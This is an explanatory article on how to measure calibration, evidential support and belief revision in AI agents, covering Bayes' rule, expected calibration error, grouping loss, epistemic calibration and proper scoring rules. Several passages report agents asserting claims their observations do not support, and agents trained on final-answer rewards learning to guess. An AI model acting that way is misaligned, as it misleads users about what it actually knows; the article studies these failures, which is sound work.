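# Measuring calibration, unsupported certainty and belief revision in learning agents

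## Confidence, evidence and lucky guesses

A learning agent is a system that takes actions or asks questions, receives observations, and changes its beliefs or behaviour in response. Examples include a robot that opens cupboards to find a parcel and a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that clicks through a website to answer a user's question. Such agents rarely see the whole situation they act in, so counting right answers measures only part of how good they are. A good agent is also as sure of a claim as its observations warrant, answers "unknown" when they don't settle the question, avoids contradicting itself, and changes its mind when new evidence calls for it. Most measures of these abilities compare an agent's confidence either with the facts or with the evidence, and the same answer can score well on one comparison and badly on the other.

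### Stated and inferred confidence

Confidence is the probability, or the verbal equivalent on a graded scale, that an agent attaches to a claim. The word has other uses that are easily confused with this one. In *Learning with Confidence*, Richardson (2025) distinguishes an agent's degree of belief in a claim from its trust in a new observation, and both from the measured reliability of the source. A person can distrust a tip and still be confident that its content is true because they already believed it.

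The simplest way to learn an agent's confidence is to ask for it. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for text-based adventure games to keep a list of short claims about its surroundings, each labelled on a seven-step scale that runs from "confirmed" through "probable" and "possible" to "unknown". A coarser statement can also work. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write a line before each action naming the answers they still regard as possible.

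Evaluators can also infer confidence without asking the agent to state it. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) give a language model a multiple-choice question and read off the probability it assigns to each option letter. They rotate the options so that a preference for a particular letter, such as A, cancels out. Evaluators can also use behaviour as evidence, since an agent that stops searching and submits an answer has treated the question as settled, whatever it wrote beforehand.

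These methods do not always give the same number. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared beliefs read from a model's internal state with beliefs the model stated, and in the early rounds of a game the internal beliefs changed in a way much closer to the ideal. Sin and colleagues found that untrained agents answered on 3 to 68% of turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent itself still listed several possible answers, depending on the model and the task. A figure for an agent's confidence therefore means little unless the reader knows how the evaluator obtained it.

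### The evidence record

An agent's evidence record is everything relevant to a claim that the agent has observed or been told up to a given moment, including anything it has since forgotten. If an agent takes a reading and then loses track of it, the reading stays in the record and the lapse counts as the agent's mistake. Sin and colleagues remove forgetting as a factor by giving every agent its full history of actions and observations at each turn.

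Background knowledge is harder to classify as evidence, because some of what a language model learned in training is good evidence. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find out what the medical website WebMD says about burnout. It reached a page of loosely related search results, such as "Diabetes Burnout", and then reported that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, which appeared nowhere on the screen. Nam and colleagues treat the answer as unsupported because the task concerned the content of a live website. They accept that this strict rule may give too little credit to answers that combine observation with common sense. The right rule seems to depend on the question, since knowledge from training is enough to name the capital of Austria but not to establish today's price of a sofa.

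### Boxes and a noisy sensor

An artificial example removes this difficulty, because we know everything the agent could know about it. Psychologists have used a similar example, the bookbag-and-poker-chip task, since the 1960s. People watch chips being drawn from one of two bags with different mixtures of colours and estimate after each draw which bag it is. This task inspired Samanta and colleagues.

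The agent faces a row of closed boxes. Each box holds one ball, which is equally likely to be red or blue. The agent can point a sensor at a box, and the sensor detects the colour correctly 80% of the time, whether the ball is red or blue. Given the ball's colour, an error in one reading does not change the chance of an error in the next. Some boxes have walls that the sensor cannot penetrate, so they give no reading.

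Suppose the sensor reads "red". Two histories could have produced this: a red ball and a correct reading, with probability 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40, or a blue ball and a wrong reading, with probability 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of an observation, takes the share of the total that belongs to the red ball:

P(red ball | "red") = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80

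For a second reading the calculation starts from 0.80 instead of 0.50, since the result of one update serves as the starting point of the next. If the sensor reads "red" again,

P(red ball | "red", "red") = (0.80 × 0.80) / (0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94

If it reads "blue" instead, the two readings cancel:

P(red ball | "red", "blue") = (0.80 × 0.20) / (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50

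Each "red" reading multiplies the odds on a red ball by four (0.80 divided by 0.20) and each "blue" reading divides them by four, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Nine "red" readings and seven "blue" give the same odds as two "red" readings, 16 to 1.

These figures are evidence-based posteriors. A claim's evidence-based posterior is the probability that an ideal reasoner would give it using only the stated prior (the probability before any observation) and the agent's evidence record. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) point out in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that it is well defined only relative to a prior. If nine boxes in ten held blue balls, a single "red" reading would raise the probability of red from 0.10 only to 0.31. The other assumptions also matter. If the sensor merely displayed its stored first reading again, the repetition would add no evidence and the figure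 would stay at 0.80. An unreadable box stays at 0.50 only because thick walls are equally common around red and blue balls. Otherwise, the lack of a reading would be evidence about the ball's color.

A posterior comes in degrees, unlike the labels "red", "blue" and "unknown". Philosophers make the same distinction between partial belief, which comes in degrees, and full belief, where a person believes a claim, disbelieves it or suspends judgement. They disagree about how the two are related, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* surveys several incompatible solutions. A simple threshold is enough for the boxes. A colour counts as settled when its evidence-based posterior reaches 0.90, and a box where neither colour reaches that level is an unknown state.

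| Readings | Posterior for red | Status at a threshold of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| None (unreadable box) | 0.50 | Unknown |
| One "red" | 0.80 | Unknown |
| One "red", one "blue" | 0.50 | Unknown |
| Two "red" | 0.94 | Red |
| Three "red" | 0.98 | Red |

Bayes' rule does not set the threshold, so the evaluator has to choose it before looking at the agent's answers. Its most debatable effect is that a box with a single reading counts as unknown, although the evidence favours one colour by four to one. With a threshold of 0.75, the same box would be settled. Even two matching readings fall just short of the 0.95 that Sin and colleagues call sufficient. A threshold of 0.90 suits someone for whom a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right one is good, and "unknown" is neutral, because naming a colour with probability 0.90 then has the same expected value as answering "unknown". Boxes also fall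 below the threshold for different reasons, which matters when scoring an agent's accuracy on unknown states.

### Truth, success rate and support

Suppose an agent meets an unreadable box and declares that the ball inside is certainly red. The ball turns out to be red, so the claim was true, but the evidence gave it a probability of 0.50. If the ball had been blue, the agent would have made the same claim from the same information, and a score for correct answers would have given it zero instead of full marks solely because the ball was different.

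Sin and colleagues give a version with four cups, one of which hides a red cylinder. The agent lifts cups 1 and 3, finds nothing, and answers "cup 4", although cup 2 is equally likely. A reward based on the final answer gives full credit if the cylinder is there, so an agent trained on such rewards learns to guess. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, built this ambiguity into an experiment by pairing each prompt with two hidden worlds that the model could not tell apart. In one run, 11 of the model's 21 unsupported claims were right by accident.

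A well-supported prediction can also be false. After two "red" readings, the ball is still blue about once in seventeen times. An agent that reported "red, 94%" in one of those cases made a false prediction, but it made no mistake, because 94% was the right confidence given the readings.

So whether a claim is true and whether the evidence supports it are separate questions. A third question, which makes sense only for a group of claims, is whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate. If an agent reads each of 100 boxes twice, the two readings will on average agree for 68 boxes, correctly for 64 and wrongly for 4. The other 32 boxes will give one reading of each colour. An agent that reports the evidence-based posterior will be 94% confident about each of the 68 boxes and right about 64 of them, which is 94%. Statisticians call an agent calibrated when its confidence matches its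 success rate.

Calibration and evidential support are different properties, and an agent can have either without the other. An agent that ignores the sensor and reports "red, 50%" for every box is perfectly calibrated, because half of the balls are red. But wherever the sensor has read "red" twice, the evidence supports a confidence of 0.94. Another agent follows Bayes' rule faithfully, but its sensor is right only 70% of the time instead of the specified 80%. After one reading, this agent claims 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time, so its confidence fits the evidence as specified but not its success rate. Calibration against outcomes tests the agent together with its model of the world, while evidential support tests only how the agent used the information it had.

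Luck averages out of success rates in the long run. An agent that becomes certain after one reading looks good on most boxes, but over many boxes it is right only 80% of the time, which reveals a 20-point gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Filbry and colleagues make the same point about experiments: a model that puts all its probability on one hypothesis after a single result may beat the ideal reasoner on one run, but it will do worse on average because it sometimes rules out the true hypothesis. An evaluator with a few dozen cases, or a user who has to act on one answer, can't rely on luck averaging out.

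### Who decides what the evidence supports

Measuring evidential support requires a reference, which the evaluator can compute in a simulated world. The programmer of the boxes set the prior and the sensor's error rate, so the evaluator needs only the list of readings to apply Bayes' rule. Sin and colleagues use simulators that check every possible hidden answer before each step and keep those that fit all the observations so far. Because the observations contain no noise, the posterior is the prior restricted to the remaining answers. The calculation does not depend on which answer is correct.

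Filbry and colleagues did this with invented proteins, whose made-up names and properties could not have appeared in any model's training data. They computed the reference from the results of the experiments that the model had chosen to run, as an evidence record requires. In the harder version of their task, no formula gives the answer, so they estimated it by random simulation. Even a simulated world therefore does not guarantee an exact reference. It can also be hard to give the reference and the agent the same information. In a film-rating task, Samanta and colleagues told the models only the average rating that each type of viewer gives a film, while their reference used the full spread of ratings. They therefore treat the reference as an upper bound, and some of the gap between it and the models reflects missing information rather than poor reasoning.

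Many tasks have no such rules for computing probabilities. In Twenty Questions, where the player has to identify an animal, nobody has a table of how likely a "yes" is for each question and animal. Filbry and colleagues took these probabilities from the model's own judgements. That tests whether the model is consistent with those judgements, so a model could pass even if its judgements about animals were badly wrong.

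Open-ended work needs a judge. For each of 220 web tasks, Nam and colleagues listed what an agent must see to justify an answer. For a question about a protection plan, the list covers the plan's name, price, accident coverage and warranty terms. A language model extracts the visible evidence from the agent's screenshots and checks the list and the agent's final claims against it. The strongest agent, built on Google's Gemini, completed 83.2% of the tasks, but it saw the required evidence and made no unsupported claims on only 48.6%.

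How far to trust such figures depends on how well judges agree. In a sample of 126 runs, the model judge matched human labels 91% of the time, and two people who wrote the lists independently arrived at equivalent requirements for 48 of 50 tasks. Some of the remaining disputes have no obvious resolution. In one, a human annotator and one model judged a page of search results sufficient, while two other models required the agent to open the city's own alerts page. Agreement is much lower where the criteria are less concrete. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two people labelled how AI systems reply to users who disagree with them. On evidential support, they chose the same label for 70% of replies, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Labels this noisy can reveal a large difference between two agents but will probably miss a small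 one.

Grades also depend heavily on what information the judge has. Singh and colleagues used a model to grade their agent's claims against the true state of the game. Sin and colleagues object that when two answers are equally likely given the agent's evidence, such a judge rewards a claim that names only the true one. In the boxes task, an agent that reported "confirmed: red" for every box that no sensor can read would get credit for half of them.

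## Calibration error

An evaluator who cannot compute what the evidence supports can still compare an agent's confidence with the facts. This requires only a list of claims, the agent's confidence in each, and a record of which claims were true. Calibration error summarizes the comparison in one number. A low value does not show that the agent's confidence follows its evidence, since the agent that ignored the sensor and reported 50% for every box would have a calibration error of zero.

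### Perfect calibration and ECE

Written as a formula, perfect calibration means that, for every confidence level c that the agent uses,

P(claim is true | stated confidence = c) = c

The population calibration error is the average distance from this ideal over all the claims the agent might make:

E |P(claim is true | stated confidence) − stated confidence|

Nobody can observe the conditional probability in this formula, so evaluators estimate it by sorting claims with similar confidence into bins. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE). With N claims in total,

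ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

where nₘ is the number of claims in bin m, accₘ is the share of them that are true, and confₘ is their average stated confidence. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to read the E as "estimated", since an average over a sample is not a true expectation.

Suppose an agent makes 50 claims at a confidence of 0.9, of which 40 are true, and 50 claims at 0.6, of which 30 are true. Then

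ECE = 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.05

A reliability diagram plots the same comparison. The horizontal axis gives stated confidence, the vertical axis gives the share of claims that were true, and each bin contributes one point. A perfectly calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the example, the point at 0.6 confidence lies on the diagonal and the point at 0.9 lies 0.1 below it. ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of claims in each bin. Because it uses distance alone, it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

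When a question has several possible answers, evaluators often check only the agent's confidence in the answer it chose. This is convenient, but it leaves the probabilities of the other answers unchecked. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a diagnosis system that assigns a 50% chance to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to various other conditions. A doctor can't learn whether the 10% is right from a check of the top answer alone.

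Suppose an agent states 0.7 for each of 100 claims, and 70 of them are true. All the claims fall in one bin with a gap of zero, so the ECE is zero, even though the agent never answers "unknown". But the agent's confidence doesn't help a user decide which claims to check, because it is the same for the true claims and the false ones. The ability to separate them is called resolution, and it affects the Brier score (the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome) but not ECE.

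### From calibration to evidence

The argument that a calibrated agent's confidence must follow its evidence needs a premise that is easy to leave out. In full, it runs as follows:

1. Among claims that the agent makes with confidence c, a share c are true.
2. Among claims with an evidence-based posterior of p, a share p are true.
3. Claims that the agent makes with the same confidence have the same posterior.
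4. Therefore, the agent's confidence in each claim equals that claim's posterior.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and in the boxes task the evaluator can ensure that the posteriors are correct. But calibration gives no reason to believe that claims held with equal confidence are backed by equal evidence. Without that assumption, we can conclude only that the posteriors of all claims at confidence c average c.

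An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still misjudge the strength of its evidence in every case. Suppose a sensor has read each of 100 boxes twice, with the same result both times, and cannot read another 100. The agent names the colour from the readings where it has them and guesses otherwise, so it will be right on about 94 of the first 100 boxes and 50 of the second, or 72% overall. If it states a confidence of 0.72 every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is too low for every box with readings and too high for every box without them.

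| Boxes | Stated confidence | Share correct | Confidence minus share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agreeing readings | 0.72 | 0.94 | −0.22 |
| No readings | 0.72 | 0.50 | +0.22 |
| All | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |

A medical risk score can have the same problem. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a calibrated classifier that gives a group of people a 60% probability of cancer. Sixty per cent of them have it, but the group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. The paper calls this error the grouping loss. For squared error, it is the variance of the true probabilities among cases that receive the same score. In the boxes example, the grouping loss is about 0.05, the square of 0.22, while the calibration error is zero.

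An evaluator rarely knows the true probability for each case, but can still measure part of the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues split the cases that share a score into regions with similar inputs and compare the regions' success rates. If cases with a score of 0.7 succeed 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another, the regions differ in a way the score doesn't reflect. This method gives only a lower bound because it leaves out differences within each region. Using it, they found grouping loss in standard image and language models, especially on data unlike the training data.

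Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, gave language models versions of the same question with different subsets of the relevant information, sampled ten answers to each version, and counted how many were correct. Before answering, the model had to indicate whether it had enough information, and they used the probability of "answer now" as its confidence. They prove that the mean squared gap between confidence and success rate equals the error in average confidence on each question plus the error in how confidence changes with the evidence. If a model's confidence on every version of a question equals that question's average success rate, the model is perfectly calibrated, but the second error is as large as the variance in success rate between versions.

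Their results show that correcting a model's calibration doesn't necessarily make changes in its confidence match changes in its success. Platt scaling, a standard method, adjusts a model's confidence by fitting a single curve to its past success. On diagnoses of emergency patients, it reduced the mean squared gap for the model Qwen3.8-27B from 0.127 to 0.099, but the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success fell from 0.35 to 0.29. The correlation rose on the two other datasets, although Platt scaling isn't designed to raise it. On the emergency diagnoses, training the model on success rates from many different subsets of evidence lowered the gap to 0.080 and raised the correlation to 0.45.

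### Calibration within evidence groups

The repair is to sort claims by the evidence behind them and compute the error separately in each group. If one number is needed, the group errors can be averaged:

grouped error = Σ (n_g / N) × ECE_g

where n_g is the number of claims in evidence group g. The agent that always states 0.72 has a grouped error of 0.22, and an agent that reports the evidence-based posterior has a grouped error of zero. With the same confidence bins, the grouped error can never be smaller than the ordinary ECE, because overconfidence in one group no longer cancels underconfidence in another. It is also worth reporting the signed gap for each group, since "22 points too confident with no evidence" is much more useful than an average.

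The groups have to reflect what the evidence shows, not just how much evidence there is. In the earlier example, 100 boxes had two readings each, and 32 of them gave one reading of each colour. An agent that guesses for those 32 is right about 80 boxes in all, so if it always states 0.80, it is calibrated within the group "two readings". But 0.80 is far too high for the 32 boxes where the readings cancel, because the agent is right about only half of them.

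Li and colleagues found that real models confuse the amount of information they have with its content. Some of their questions require a chain of three facts, each in its own paragraph, and each step depends on the answer to the one before. Given only the first two paragraphs, an untrained model had a confidence of 0.71 but answered correctly only 6% of the time. Training lowered its confidence to 0.16. In a medical case, a newborn's X-ray showed an obstruction but not its cause, and a biopsy settled the diagnosis. With the history and the X-ray, the untrained model's confidence was 0.99, but only 40% of its answers were correct. When it also had the biopsy, its confidence was 1.00 and all of its answers were correct. After training, its confidence was 0.51 without the biopsy and 0.97 with it.

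Their reference is the model's success rate, which is not quite the same as evidential support. If a model can answer from memory, its evidence counts as sufficient even when the text contains nothing relevant. That is reasonable for deciding whether to answer, but evaluating whether the observations justify the answer still requires a posterior or a judge.

Confidence need not fall in proportion to the amount of evidence. An ideal reasoner's confidence would fall by less than 0.03 percentage points if it had six agreeing sensor readings instead of 18. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that cutting the number of video frames from 18 to 6 changed a model's confidence by less than 6%, and treats this as a failure because the evidence had fallen by 67%. Whether the model should have become less sure depends on how much information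 the missing frames contained. Its error rate at a fixed confidence threshold was similar with 6 and 18 frames, which suggests that the small change in confidence was at least partly appropriate.

Some measures group by evidence without using probabilities. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) labels the evidence a search agent has found at each turn as poor, partial or good, and records how often the agent answers in each case. Its "calibration error" is the distance from a policy of answering only when the evidence is good. This detects both premature answers and excessive caution, but it can't be compared with an ECE, despite its name, because an answer with 60% confidence counts the same as one with complete certainty.

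Pooling can hide overconfidence as well as evidence. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that combining all stages of long tasks hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later stages.

### Faults of the binned estimate

ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. Suppose an agent makes 50 claims at 0.72, of which 40 are true, and 50 claims at 0.78, of which 35 are true. A single bin from 0.7 to 0.8 has an average confidence of 0.75 and a success rate of 0.75, so the ECE is zero. If the evaluator splits the bin at 0.75, each half has a gap of 0.08, so the ECE is 0.08. The single bin hides the fact that the claims the agent is more confident about are less often true.

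Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, cancellation of this kind can make the binned error smaller than the true error but never larger. They also show that for any choice of bins, there is a case where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In a test on an image classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, while finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

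When data are limited, using more bins creates the opposite problem, making ECE overstate the calibration error. Suppose an agent reads each box once and correctly states 0.80. In a sample of ten boxes, it will often be right about seven or nine instead of eight, and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as an error. The expected ECE is about 0.10 for ten boxes, 0.03 for 100 and 0.01 for 1,000, although the true calibration error is zero in each case. The 0.05 in the first example is barely above the 0.044 that a perfectly calibrated agent with 50 claims at 0.9 and 50 at 0.6 would score on average through chance alone.

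Roelofs and colleagues measured this bias by simulating data with a known calibration error, using confidence distributions from real image classifiers. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size. In a separate simulation, detecting an error of 2 percentage points required more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points were reliably detectable. These figures are for a root-mean-square version of ECE, but they suggest a difficulty for research on agents, where a single case may be a long task and large samples are hard to collect. With the 220 web tasks that Nam and colleagues used, for instance, only large miscalibration would be detectable.

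Grouping by evidence makes the shortage of data worse. If an evaluator divides 1,000 claims among 100 combinations of evidence and confidence, each combination has only ten, and even a perfectly calibrated agent that states 0.80 would appear to have an error of about 0.10. A few broad evidence groups that the evaluator fixes in advance usually work better than many narrow ones.

### Alternatives to fixed bins

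The simplest improvement is to use equal-mass bins, which each contain the same number of claims. Many models state high confidence most of the time, so bins of equal width put nearly all claims into the top bin. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-mass bins consistently had less bias. They also propose adding bins for as long as the success rate rises from each bin to the next. This rule assumes that a model's claims are more often true when it is more confident, so the resulting bins could hide the reversal between 0.72 and 0.78 described above. An agent that uses only a few confidence levels doesn't need the rule, because each level can have its own bin.

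Another approach is to estimate the contribution of noise and subtract it. The debiased estimator works with squared gaps. From the squared gap in each bin it subtracts acc × (1 − acc) / (n − 1), where n is the number of claims in the bin. In the first example, this gives

0.9 bin: (0.80 − 0.90)² − (0.80 × 0.20) / 49 ≈ 0.0067

0.6 bin: (0.60 − 0.60)² − (0.60 × 0.40) / 49 ≈ −0.0049

The correction lowers the average from 0.0050 to 0.0009, removing more than four fifths of the apparent error. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of samples the corrected estimator needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the number the uncorrected one needs grows in proportion to the number of bins. The correction does not fix cancellation within a bin.

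*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids bins by learning a correction to the model's confidence from one part of the data and testing it on the rest. To estimate the average absolute error, the correction only has to identify correctly whether each confidence is too high or too low. If a confidence of 0.9 looks too high in the first part purely by chance, it is about as likely to look too low as too high in the rest, so the noise averages out. On average, the estimate does not exceed the true error. The method can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

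In a comparison of 17 estimators on data with a known calibration error, most methods that fitted and measured the error on the same data overestimated it in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for versions of the new method. For the ordinary absolute error, however, 15 equal-mass bins did about as well as the recommended version. The new method's advantage was much clearer for problems with more than two classes. The test sets had between 915 and 10,177 cases, so the comparison gives little evidence about experiments with a few dozen agent runs.

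Other measures estimate a different quantity, because a tiny change in confidence can greatly change even the population error. Suppose an agent states a probability of 0.50 that the ball is red for every unreadable box, and its error is zero. Now suppose that, by some quirk, it states 0.501 for all boxes with red balls and 0.499 for all boxes with blue ones. Every claim at 0.501 is then true and every claim at 0.499 is false, so the population error jumps to 0.499. Distance to calibration avoids this by measuring how far the agent's probabilities are from the nearest perfectly calibrated set, which here is only 0.001.

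The smooth calibration error has a similar effect. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) defines it as the largest average an evaluator can get by weighting the difference between outcome and confidence by a function of the confidence. The function must stay between −1 and 1 and cannot change faster than the confidence, so it must give 0.499 and 0.501 nearly the same weight. In the example, the smooth error is about 0.0005. The two measures can differ in size, but each bounds the other, so if one is close to zero, the other must be too.

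Kernel methods replace bins with a weighted average over nearby confidence levels. This removes the sharp edges between bins, but the evaluator must choose how wide a range counts as nearby, and a poor choice can make the estimate inaccurate. The kernel estimator that Roelofs and colleagues tested had the least bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most for realistic ones. In Berta and colleagues' tests with more than two classes, another kernel estimator overestimated the calibration error in 99% of trials.

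All of these methods still measure calibration over the whole set of claims. The agent that states 0.72 for every box has a true calibration error of zero, so a perfect estimator would return zero.

### Reports of the agent's own ignorance

An agent can assign a probability of 0.50 because it has evidence that a coin is fair or because it has no evidence about the question at all. Some systems try to distinguish these cases by reporting a spread of probabilities instead of a single one. In an ensemble, for example, several models each give a probability. The system uses their average as its prediction and their variance as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty from a lack of knowledge.

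Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a test for such reports. A system is epistemically calibrated if, among all cases for which it gives the same distribution of probabilities, the share of true claims equals the average of that distribution. The Expected Epistemic Calibration Error (EECE) estimates the departure from this ideal. It sorts cases into bins according to the probabilities from all the members together, and then computes

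EECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |average over members of (accₘ − confₘₕ)² − varₘ|

where confₘₕ is the average confidence of member h in bin m, and varₘ is the average variance between members. The formula compares the members' squared error with the variance that the system reports.

Hoarau's own proof shows that this comparison is simpler than it looks. For cases with the same distribution of probabilities and a success rate of r,

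average of (r − member's probability)² = (r − average probability)² + variance

Subtracting the variance leaves only (r − average probability)². Apart from the effects of binning, EECE is therefore an ordinary squared calibration error within groups of cases that have the same reported spread. These groups are like evidence groups, but they are based on the system's own report of its ignorance instead of the evidence record.

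This can expose the agent that always states 0.72. Suppose the agent is an ensemble of two models. Both give 0.72 for boxes with two agreeing readings, but for unreadable boxes one gives 0.47 and the other 0.97. The average is always 0.72, and the ECE is zero. EECE treats the two kinds of box separately and comes to about 0.05, the square of the 0.22 gap in each group. If both models gave 0.72 for every box, EECE would also be zero, because the agent's report would not distinguish the two kinds.

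EECE also doesn't test whether the amount of reported ignorance is right. Suppose two models estimate the probability that an unreadable box holds a red ball. Estimates of 0.4 and 0.6 have the correct average of 0.5, and so do estimates of 0 and 1. The first pair shows mild uncertainty and the second extreme disagreement, but both have an EECE of zero. Hoarau describes epistemic calibration as a match between reported uncertainty and actual error, but the match is automatic whenever the average is right.

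In Hoarau's image classification experiments, DropConnect and MC-Dropout, which randomly switch off parts of a neural network, had low EECE, while random forests had the highest of the ensemble methods. Estimating EECE requires a lot of data because the number of combinations of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of models. With 10,000 test cases, about 200 bins worked well on a simple artificial problem. Coarse bins can also create an error where none exists. If one model gives 0.4 and 0.6 for two cases in a bin and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4, both models average 0.5, so their disagreements cancel, but the reported variance remains.

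*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a way to evaluate systems that express ignorance. Its score compares systems that report single probabilities, distributions or sets of probabilities, and the user decides how to trade accuracy against precision. This helps the user choose between systems, which is a different task from checking whether a report of ignorance is justified.

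A more basic difficulty is that disagreement between models may not reflect ignorance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden fair coin determines the answer to one question, and all the training data come from questions unrelated to the coin. No amount of this data reduces the model's ignorance, but looking at the coin once would remove it. Young proves that under one kind of training the disagreement between models shrinks to zero here, and that under another it depends on the random settings at the start of training. In the first case, every model would give a probability of 0.50, so the ignorance measured from their disagreement would be zero. Over many such coins, the ensemble's average prediction of 0.50 would be correct, so EECE would also be zero.

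## Scoring rules and the calibration of forecasters

An agent that always states its overall success rate has no calibration error, so evaluators need a measure that ranks it below an agent whose confidence follows the evidence. Scoring rules do this by giving each stated probability a penalty that depends on the outcome. The average penalty reflects both calibration and resolution. Weather forecasting and forecasting tournaments have produced long records of these scores, for people and more recently for AI systems.

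### The Brier and logarithmic scores

With q for the stated probability and y for the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), the formula for the Brier score is

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened:

log score = −(1/N) Σ ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. An agent that says 0.50 every time gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69. Some older work uses Brier's original version, which adds the squared errors for "true" and "false" and so gives Brier scores twice as large.

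Both scores are proper, which means that an agent gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the agent believes a claim with probability p and reports q. Its expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p.

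Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. For example, an evaluator might use the distance between probability and outcome instead of its square. After one "red" reading, the posterior probability that the ball is red is 0.80. Reporting 0.80 gives an expected penalty of 0.32, but claiming certainty lowers it to 0.20, so the agent does better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.16 to 0.20. Under the logarithmic score, it raises the expected penalty from 0.50 to infinity, because the agent has given zero probability to something that happens one time in five.

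If p is the evidence-based posterior, then (q − p)² is the amount by which the agent's expected Brier score exceeds an ideal reasoner's. The agent that stated 0.72 both for 100 boxes with two agreeing readings and for 100 unreadable boxes has an expected Brier score of 0.201. An ideal reasoner would say 0.94 for the first group and 0.50 for the second, for an expected score of 0.153. The difference of about 0.049 is the grouping loss.

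### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score splits into three parts. Group the claims by stated probability, and let tₖ be the share of true claims in group k and t the share overall. Then

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(qₖ − tₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(tₖ − t)² + t(1 − t)

The first part, called reliability, is the squared calibration error, so a high value is bad despite the name. Resolution, which is subtracted, measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the average. The remaining part, uncertainty, depends only on the questions. The split is exact when all claims in a group have the same stated probability, but only approximate when a bin groups claims with different probabilities.

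The agent in the earlier example made 50 claims at 0.9, of which 40 were true, and 50 at 0.6, of which 30 were true. Its reliability is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. Its success rates of 0.8 and 0.6 each lie 0.1 from the average of 0.7, so its resolution is 0.010. The agent that assigns 0.7 to every claim, with 70 of 100 true, has no calibration error and no resolution.

| Agent | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
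|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.205 |
| Always states 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

The better-calibrated agent has the worse Brier score. It also has the worse logarithmic score, but only slightly (0.611 against 0.609, where lower is better). If the other agent had said 0.92 instead of 0.9, it would still have had the better Brier score (0.207), but its logarithmic score would have been worse (0.622 against 0.611) because ten of its confident claims were false. Under a proper score, each agent does best in expectation by reporting what it believes, but two proper scores can still rank imperfect agents differently.

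Foster and Hart (2023) give an extreme case in which it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

Because uncertainty belongs to the questions, raw Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. If the events in question happen 10% of the time, someone who says 10% every time gets 0.09, which looks much better than 0.205 and requires no knowledge of any individual case. The Brier skill score corrects for this by dividing by the uncertainty:

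skill = 1 − Brier score / t(1 − t)

A skill of zero means that a forecaster does no better than someone who always states the base rate, the share of events that happen overall. The first agent in the table has a skill of 0.024.

### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, asked what forecasters should expect of their own calibration. He considered a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the rules of probability and so cannot commit the forecaster to a set of bets that is certain to lose. Each day the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, knowing everything that has happened so far.

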